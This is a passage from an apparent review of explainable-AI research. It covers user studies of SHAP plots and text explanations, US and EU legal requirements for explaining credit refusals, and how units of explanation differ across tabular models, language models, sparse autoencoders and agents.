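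The last column of the table gives another reason to distrust ratings. Nearly 40 per cent of the people with the least accurate heat maps thought they understood an AI they could barely predict. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, but almost unrelated otherwise. Users of a real system usually don't know how correct its explanations are, so they can't tell when to trust their own sense of understanding.

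### Reading too much into a plot

Readers can also interpret a plot correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues) compared four kinds of explanation in an online study with 200 people. Feature importance was one of the two kinds that people understood best and one of the two that they over-interpreted most often. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

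Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined how people misread explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One participant saw that three features had counted against an applicant and concluded, "so their values were low and we need to increase them", which the plot doesn't support. Showing several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably correct such mistakes, because some participants took apparent agreement between two plots as confirmation of a wrong reading.

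The researchers then built a chatbot that answers questions about the plot. If a question can't be answered from the plot, the chatbot explains why and offers another explanation that does answer it. They tested the chatbot with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP plots. Some test questions could be answered from the plot, while for others the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The chatbot was available before the test but not during it.

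| Help with the SHAP plot | Questions the plot can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explains the plot's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Learning to choose "cannot tell" more often would improve only the last column, so the rise in the middle column suggests that people also understood the plots better. But people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the gain may come from the extra time and practice.

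This is some of the best evidence for using text and scores together, but the chatbot's text explains how to read the plot and what the plot leaves out, while a SHAPstory tries to explain the decision. The second chatbot also gave people new evidence, such as what would happen if one feature changed, which rewriting the SHAP scores as text could not provide.

### Decisions and confidence

People may understand an explanation and still not make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and possible card fraud. They always saw the model's risk score, and in most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The values came from eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differed in how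 they filled in missing features.

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those with no explanation, and these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. The size of the error in the model's own score mattered much more. Confidence was higher with every version, and three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. This doesn't prove that people relied too much on the model, since their decisions were about as accurate as without an explanation. But reviewers who are more confident without being more accurate have less reason to check doubtful cases.

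People also found some versions clearer than others, and standard computational measures, including a deletion test of faithfulness, didn't predict these ratings. Reviewers were less confident with explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study provides limited evidence about experts. It also can't separate the effects of scores and text, because the bars and sentences always appeared together.

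Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, isolated the effect of adding text to scores, but they used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. The same two models wrote the explanations, using SHAP scores from a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. They then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. The second experiment repeated the first one's task to test the effect of irrelevant text.

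| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

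None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Between the first two rows, accuracy without text changed from 41.7 to 45.0 per cent although the task and the evidence were the same, which shows how much the results vary by chance. The experiments provide no evidence of a benefit from text, but they don't rule out a small one.

In the repeated task, the judges sometimes received text about a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong text. The increase with the right text was clearly significant, while the increase with the wrong text was borderline. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The results suggest this, but the wrong text still contained some relevant information, because it described the same household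 and forecasting model.

The most worrying result is in the last two rows. The researchers created unusual inputs by making earlier electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges wrongly called 70 per cent of the resulting forecasts reliable without text and 85 per cent with it. They also called more of the normal forecasts reliable with text, so the text seems to have made them more willing to accept any forecast. The text described the scores without mentioning that the inputs made no sense for the season. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text.

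They expect people to be even more susceptible to fluent text than language models are. That may be true of confidence, but text could also improve people's understanding more than it improves a model's. A language model can already read a table of scores, so it gains little from having the table restated in words. A lay reader who can't interpret the table has much more to gain, as the comprehension test with SHAPstories suggests.

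Earlier studies of people support the concern about decisions. The same paper cites two from 2021. In one, people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. In the other, by Bansal and others, explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI.

### Weighing the studies

These experiments mostly answer different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

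| Study | Readers | What the researchers compared | Same facts in each format? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martens and colleagues | 68 lay people | story or SHAP plot | no | comprehension |
| Deng and colleagues | 240 adults | story or direct text, both with a graph | yes | causal reasoning |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | 335 lay people | signed scores, unsigned scores or none | no | predicting the model |
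| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 people, including 5 fraud analysts | scores with short text, or neither | no | decisions |
| Lukassen and colleagues | 2 language models | scores with or without text | largely, since the text restates the scores | judgments about forecasts |

The case for text is strongest for lay readers who need to know what a set of scores shows. The case for stories is weaker, because the only one of these studies that gave people the same facts in both formats found at most a small advantage. Signed scores help people predict what a model will do if they can read the display. Neither scores nor text clearly improved decisions in these experiments, and both can increase confidence.

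There is especially little evidence on how text affects people's decisions. The study that isolated the effect of text used language models as readers, and the one that measured people's decisions on real tasks didn't separate text from scores. A better experiment would randomly give doctors a SHAP plot alone, the same plot with a few direct sentences, or the plot with a story based on the same facts. Some of the model's predictions would have to be wrong, because if the model were always right, any explanation that made doctors agree with it more often would look helpful.

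## What do credit and data-protection laws ask an explanation to contain?

When a lender refuses Rosa's application, United States law requires it to give her its main reasons. European Union law lets her ask how an automated decision used her data.

### The US adverse action notice

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to tell refused applicants why. The detailed rule is *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender that refuses it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The reasons must include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

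The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't omit a principal reason because its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

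The unit of explanation in a notice can therefore be just the name of a factor, with no number or direction.

A circular on complex models (CFPB, 2024) describes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. In it, the CFPB warned lenders against reasons that were too broad, such as "insufficient credit references" when the real reason was "insufficient bank references". In 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular and a 2022 circular confirming that lenders with complex algorithms still had to give accurate reasons. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that the law and the official interpretation haven't changed on this. The most recent amendment, which the law firm Cooley describes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, took effect on 21 July 2026. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal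 impact on different groups, but left the notice requirement in place.

### Choosing the reasons

The official interpretation gives two examples of how to choose reasons when a lender uses a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and pick the factors where she falls furthest short. The average can be that of all applicants or only of those at or just above the pass mark. In this invented scorecard, the two methods give different results:

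| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Debt | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 18 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for debt when she is compared with the average of people who barely passed, but 25 points for payment history when she is compared with the average of all applicants. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore give her different main reasons while both following an approved method. Because the points add up, each shortfall equals the size of the factor's Shapley value with the comparison group's average as the baseline, so the approved methods in effect produce feature scores.

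Choosing reasons is harder when factors interact. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for this at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
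3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the highest scores in the notice.

The applicant never sees the scores. She also doesn't learn how the factors combined, or about any that didn't make the list.

Grouping features can remove information the applicant needs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A high score for the group doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation, which is the share of the limit in use. The lender can't avoid this by scoring the features separately and adding up the results, because the total generally differs from the group's score.

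### What the law settles about the bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues used the Wells Fargo procedure as a test case for their view that a standard of faithfulness must fit an explanation's purpose. For notices of a fixed length, choosing the highest-scoring factors is the same as choosing the notice whose factors have the highest mean Shapley value. They asked whether the law supports ranking notices by this mean.

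They conclude that it supports a reference close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the two official methods already compares her with people who barely passed. Such a reference also shows her where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this choice, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The choice could substantially change the reasons given. If an applicant has eight years of credit history, the same as people who barely passed, but the favourable profile has 20, the notice might list the length of her credit history as a reason for refusal even though it was long enough.

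The law doesn't settle how an explanation should treat interactions between features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries each have a separate effect.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
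|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the lender had the wrong figure for utilisation, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though the error could decide the outcome. She is 9.5 above the reference. If the lender accepts anyone up to 6 above it, correcting the utilisation figure would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan, while correcting either factor in the notice would leave her at 6.5 or 7. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but not with a model that has many more factors.

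Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. Shanklin and colleagues note that this method attributes nothing to either of two factors when each is enough by itself to trigger a penalty. This happens in Rosa's case, where correcting only her income or only her debt changes nothing. The bank's procedure would give both factors the same positive score, so a notice with two reasons would correctly include both. But Rosa wouldn't learn from it that she has to correct both to get the loan.

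Splitting joint effects is therefore defensible if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for a refusal, but harder to defend if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors and improve their chances. Shanklin and colleagues leave that choice open, as does the regulation. A lender could reduce the conflict by also testing which corrections would reverse the decision and naming the factors involved.

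### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right to see how others use her data. When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the GDPR permits the decision under a contract or with her consent, Article 22 also lets her give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

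In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice decided what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score indicating very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

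That court's expert wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check her result. The Court of Justice instead held on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a firm can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

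The judgment also suggests that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Rosa could learn this from a sentence saying that the lender requires both a steady income and low debt, but not from a table of Shapley values.

The Court of Justice held that a firm claiming trade-secret protection must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person can see. Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement.

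The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation when a separate law on AI took effect in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system as the basis for a decision that seriously affects a person. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can also apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty is less specific than the GDPR ruling, but it could require a lender to explain what the loan officer did with the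 score.

It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The AI Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, apply only from 2 December 2027. The delay covers credit assessment (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not itself postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the classification rules apply.

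Lenders that buy their models may also struggle to comply before December 2027, when the provider's duty to supply instructions for the system begins to apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that lenders depend on those instructions for the information they need.

### How legal experts judged SHAP plots

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The experts imagined they were legal advisers to a bank whose random forest, trained on the South German Credit data, had refused a customer credit. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

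Everyone saw a SHAP plot of the model's overall behaviour (global SHAP) and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were local SHAP, a SHAP plot for the customer; DiCE, which gave changed versions of the application that the model would have accepted; and LORE, which gave a rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
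|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | no | no | no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | evenly split | evenly split | no |
| DiCE | 6 | mostly no | yes, by a small majority | no |
| LORE | 4 | evenly split | no or undecided | mixed |

The experts objected that the global plot contained nothing about the customer. One suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would affect the decision. The local plot was also hard to read, and one expert called it "too difficult for me". Another thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since the plot at least showed them where to ask questions.

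DiCE came closest to the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. Experts liked the information about individual features, and one noted that it would let customers check their data. One expert thought DiCE would please customers because it told them how to improve their chances, but found it no help in assessing discrimination.

Several experts wanted text alongside the plots, in plain language and with the reasons for the decision. This is only weak evidence that text would work better, because every explanation in the study already came with a short description and none was mainly text. The groups were also very small, with only four people judging LORE. Still, if specialists in this area of law can't follow a SHAP plot, a lender has little reason to assume that its customers can.

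### What an applicant needs in order to object

Both the US rules and the GDPR require an explanation to be true of the decision. US lenders must name factors they "actually" scored, and the Court of Justice used the same word to describe the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. Feature scores have an advantage because a lender can calculate them from the model that made the decision. But they are true only relative to a reference, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence* points out that scores can add up perfectly even if the reference is inappropriate.

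Text can fail this requirement more directly. GPT-4o mini's explanations of students' results sometimes cited poor health, which the model being explained hadn't used. A similar sentence in a US credit notice would break the rule against naming factors that the lender didn't score. A lender that used a language model to make decisions also couldn't rely on that model's own explanation unless the lender had tested whether the stated reasons affected the answer.

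An explanation can also be true and easy to read but of little use for contesting a decision. What an applicant needs depends on her objection:

| Objection | Information she needs |
|---|---|
| The lender has the wrong data about me | The values it used, including for factors that had a small score |
| The lender applied its rules wrongly | The rules, and the results for changed versions of the application |
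| The lender shouldn't use this factor | The factors in the model, the lender's reasons for using them and results for other applicants |

A table of feature scores may include the values but not the rules. A US notice may contain neither, since it can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating the length the lender had on record. European applicants don't need the explanation to check their data, because the GDPR gives them a separate right of access.

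The last objection is the hardest to support with any explanation of a single decision. Rosa's lender could truthfully state its rule, give the values it recorded and show which changes would reverse the refusal. That would help her find a mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the income requirement was justified or whether it excluded some groups of applicants more than others.

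## Can the same units be used for every kind of model?

A lender's legal duty to explain a refusal doesn't depend on whether it used a scorecard, a random forest or a language model. Auditors and applicants would have less to learn if the explanations didn't depend on it either. But using "the same" explanations for every model could mean three things:

- the same formula, so that one calculation produces the scores for every model;
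- the same meaning, so that a score of 0.3, or the sentence "income was the main reason", makes the same claim about any model;
- the same test, so that one procedure can judge every explanation.

The same formula, Shapley's rule, works on any model whose output can be calculated with some features missing, and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the resulting contributions as independent of the model's architecture.

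A developer still has to decide what counts as a feature and what happens when one is missing, so the formula doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. With text, masking one token and rerunning the model can also change how the model represents the other tokens, as *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) points out. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) recommends first asking "what is a player in our problem?", where the players are the things that share the credit.

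### How grouping changes a score

Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 when a message contains at least two of the words "credit", "card" and "offer", and 0 otherwise. For a message with all three, adding the words one at a time changes the output from 0 to 1 at the second word. Each word comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Now suppose a developer treats "credit card" as one phrase that is either present or absent. The phrase produces an output of 1 with or without "offer", so it scores 1. "Offer" never changes the output and scores 0, although the filter, the message and the formula are the same as before.

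Both sets of scores are correct. "Offer" scored 1/3 because it matters when only one of the other two words is present, and the grouping rules out that case. The original scores for "credit" and "card" add up to 2/3, not 1, so the phrase's score doesn't follow from the scores of its words. Naudot and colleagues conclude that scores from different groupings aren't directly comparable.

They also describe other rules for dividing the credit. The Owen value divides it among the groups and then within each group, which gives "credit" and "card" 1/2 each and leaves "offer" at 0. Another rule credits the number of words present instead of particular words, so the first word scores 0, the second 1 and the third 0. Unlike the other scores, these show that the filter needs two words, but they don't show which ones.

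Grouping features is harmless in a linear model, because a group's score always equals the sum of its members' scores. In other models, the group's score can differ from that sum only if a joint effect involves at least two members of the group and a feature outside it. The spam filter has such an effect, because any two of the three words are enough to flag a message and the third adds nothing.

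Each language model has a tokeniser that already groups text into tokens. Suppose the message spells "creditcard" as one word, and two models both follow the spam filter's rule. One tokeniser splits the word into "credit" and "card", while the other keeps it whole. The token score for "offer" would then be 1/3 in one model and 0 in the other, so a reader might think that only one model uses "offer". To compare the models fairly, an auditor could remove the same whole words from both inputs.

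### Units by kind of model

| Kind of model | Possible units | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | columns | whoever prepared the data |
| Tree ensemble | columns or groups of columns | whoever prepared the data; the developer of the explanation, for groups |
| Image network | pixels, patches or regions | the developer, often with a program that divides the image |
| Language model | tokens, words, sentences or pairs of phrases | the tokeniser's designers, for tokens; the developer of the explanation, for the rest |
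| Agent | actions, observations or whole runs | whoever decides what to log and what counts as a mistake |

Linear models and tree ensembles can share the same columns, but a forest's scores may consist largely of joint effects, which a linear model's scores don't contain. The best way to group features also depends on the question. Naudot and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that uses the transaction amount, the hour and three signs of a suspicious login: an unexpected location, a foreign internet address and a VPN, which hides the user's location. Separate scores suit a developer who wants to know which sign the model is most sensitive to, while a single score for the group suits an investigator who wants to know how much the login mattered overall.

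*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that image patches make better units than tokens. A patch showing a dog's ear may matter because of its shape, colour or texture, but these possibilities are few and closely related. By contrast, the token "Socrates" in an argument that Socrates is mortal could matter as a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise, part of a pattern of reasoning or a capitalised word. A score for the token can't distinguish these roles. The argument is convincing about tokens but slightly overstates the case for patches, which can't capture a property such as a sepia tone.

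Larger units of text remove some of the ambiguity. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases across 12 combinations of two older language models (BERT and BART), two datasets and three scoring methods. Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 combinations. Pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency in 7 and helped most with predicting the model's outputs in 9. Hong and Roth likewise found whole sentences far more helpful than tokens.

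A pair of phrases contains more words than a single token, so it would have an unfair advantage in a test that keeps or deletes the top-ranked units. Sun and colleagues therefore gave every kind of explanation the same number of tokens. But to do this, they split the pairs into individual tokens, so their deletion tests did not measure whether two phrases work together, which is the reason for scoring pairs.

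### Do networks have natural units of their own?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a neural network's activations down into a few directions from a learned dictionary, don't find units that are "canonical", meaning unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller meaningful parts). Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would find a fixed set of concepts that the network computes with, so that nobody would have to choose the units.

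One experiment tested completeness by adding features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations better, the added feature contained something it had missed. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE half that size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

Training another SAE on the directions of a large SAE, instead of on activations, tests whether the large SAE's features are atomic. In one such test, the second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the breakdown is incomplete, because the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance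 in the directions.

Training can favour compound features because it rewards an SAE for using few features at once. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine compound features, such as "blue square", each description needs only one. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

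It is also doubtful that a model has a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point between training runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features. Only 30 per cent of the features were the same across runs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest argument for natural units. They assume that every activation combines a few "atoms" from a large dictionary. They prove that, if the atoms combine freely enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer atoms per input. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total would need at least twice as many atoms for some inputs. The atoms must combine freely enough because, if "blue" and "square" always had equal strength, a single "blue square" direction could describe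 every blue square exactly.

The theory predicts that SAEs find the most common atoms first and keep them as the SAEs get larger. In tests on two models that turn text into numerical representations, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE tested, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones, as Peng and colleagues had predicted. These results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, since common features could be stable while rare ones depend on chance. They don't show that a model uses the stable features to produce its answers.

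Features can also make poor units even if they are stable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes that a good set of units should have no duplicate or unused units, cover every concept, give each unit one meaning and need only a few units for any input. The study evaluated more than 600 SAEs, partly by giving a language model only a description of a feature and asking it to rank three texts by how strongly the feature would respond to them. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the activations, and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time.

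The gap is small, but it affects the features that matter most in an explanation, which also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", yet strengthening either raised the model's score for the same next word. An explanation that treated them as separate concepts would split one kind of influence by the grammar of the sentence.

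### Sharing features between models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models from different developers. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of the same text, however many tokens each model used. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs did, and its labels carried over between models.

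*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method, which first translates each model's activations into a common form. When two models read the same text, about 24 of the 32 most active features were the same. This also held for a model the researchers had left out when training the SAE.

Both methods train the translation between models, and SharedSAE explicitly rewards features from one model for rebuilding another's activations. The results therefore show that people can describe several language models in common units, not that the models naturally compute with those units. Ognev and colleagues claim only that the models can be described this way. A shared dictionary would not help with a random forest, which has no activations to describe.

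### Units fixed during training

A developer can also choose the units first and train a model to use them. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, whose training data carried labels for more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for a possible next token *y* is a sum:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the part not attributed to any concept. Because this sum is part of the model's calculation, nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards. Retraining the model can still change the contributions, but the list of concepts and the treatment of missing tokens stay the same, which avoids one source of the instability described earlier.

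Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for comparable open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. So fixed units don't necessarily make a model much less capable. But one company chose its units, and a model trained with another list would need different explanations.

### Explaining a whole sequence of actions

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to 13 May, but the agent notes the date as 15 May. It then searches for flights on the 15th and books one. Feature scores for the booking would probably be highest for the search results. The scores could be faithful to the last action, but the mistake happened two steps earlier, when the agent noted the wrong date.

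Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that the unit of explanation for an agent should be its trajectory, the whole sequence of states, actions and observations:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

One proposal is to give the reader a record of the run, the evidence behind each step, and the results of checks such as a replay. In the airline example, the record would show where the wrong date first appeared.

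In the paper's main experiment, an agent attempted 50 airline tasks, and GPT-5 read the logs and flagged six kinds of problem. It flagged inconsistent record-keeping in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. These percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's table of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six kinds of problem, chance could explain part of the difference. Incorrect use of tools was more common in successful runs.

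The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and calculated SHAP values for it. The values ranked the problems across all the runs but didn't identify the step where any one run had failed. Chaduvula and colleagues present this as a limit of feature scores, but the scores couldn't have identified the step in this experiment, because the regression's only inputs were one flag per problem for each whole run. The flags also don't prove what caused a failure.

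A fairer comparison would score the steps themselves. For example, correcting the date in the agent's notes and rerunning the rest would test a cause directly. But scoring every step with Shapley's rule would be difficult, because the rule requires an output for every set of steps. With the right date, the agent would have searched for other flights, so there may be no sensible way to keep the original booking while removing the mistake that led to it. A trajectory is therefore a better unit for finding where things went wrong, and rerunning it with one change is a better way to check the answer than computing a full set of scores.

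### Can text describe every model?

Text is the only format that suits everything from a decision tree to an agent. The sentence "this lender requires both a steady income and low debt" explains Rosa's refusal, and "the agent wrote down the wrong date" explains the airline booking. Readers can understand both sentences without knowing what a baseline is.

Explanations of different models can share a format without drawing on the same source of evidence. A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, but a random forest or an ordinary image classifier can't, so someone has to write one using scores or experiments.

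Sentences can also be ambiguous. "Income was the main reason" could mean that income had the largest score, that it was necessary for the decision, or that it was sufficient. Writers can avoid this by stating what would happen after a particular change, such as "with a steady income and nothing else changed, the lender would still refuse". Such a claim means the same thing for a decision tree as for an image network. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so a claim about one has to state how often the answer would change.

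Such claims also allow a common test, simulatability, which can be applied to a table, a sentence or a log. The test works best for comparing explanations of one model on the same cases. A gain of 10 percentage points on loan applications isn't equivalent to the same gain on airline tasks, because the tester has to choose different changes and one setting may be easier to predict without an explanation.

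### The case for fixed units and the case for varying them

The strongest reason to require the same units is that choosing them freely can hide a feature's influence. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of three marks against them: a missed payment, high debt and a certain postcode. An applicant has all three, so each scores 1/3. If the lender combines the missed payment and the debt into "credit record", that factor scores 1 and the postcode scores 0. Yet the postcode would decide the outcome for anyone with just one of the other marks. A regulator could prevent this by setting the factors before the lender calculates any scores.

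Fixed units also let people compare models. If a bank replaces a random forest with a neural network but keeps the same columns, baseline and output, differences in the feature scores reflect differences between the models. If the bank also changes the units, the differences could come from the models or the units.

The argument for varying the units is that no single kind can answer every question. Column scores can help a developer debug a forest of decision trees, but a long conversation has no columns to score. Token scores for an agent's final action could fill pages without showing that the agent wrote down the wrong date. Even for one model, an applicant may need a few familiar factors, while an auditor needs every input listed separately to check whether the model uses a forbidden one.

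Both sides have a point, and their demands mostly apply to different comparisons. Two credit models that answer the same question about the same applicants should have the same units, and so should two language models that read the same text, even if their tokenisers split it differently. There is much less reason for a credit model and an agent to share units, but explanations of both can be required to name a change that someone could make and to state correctly what the model would then do.
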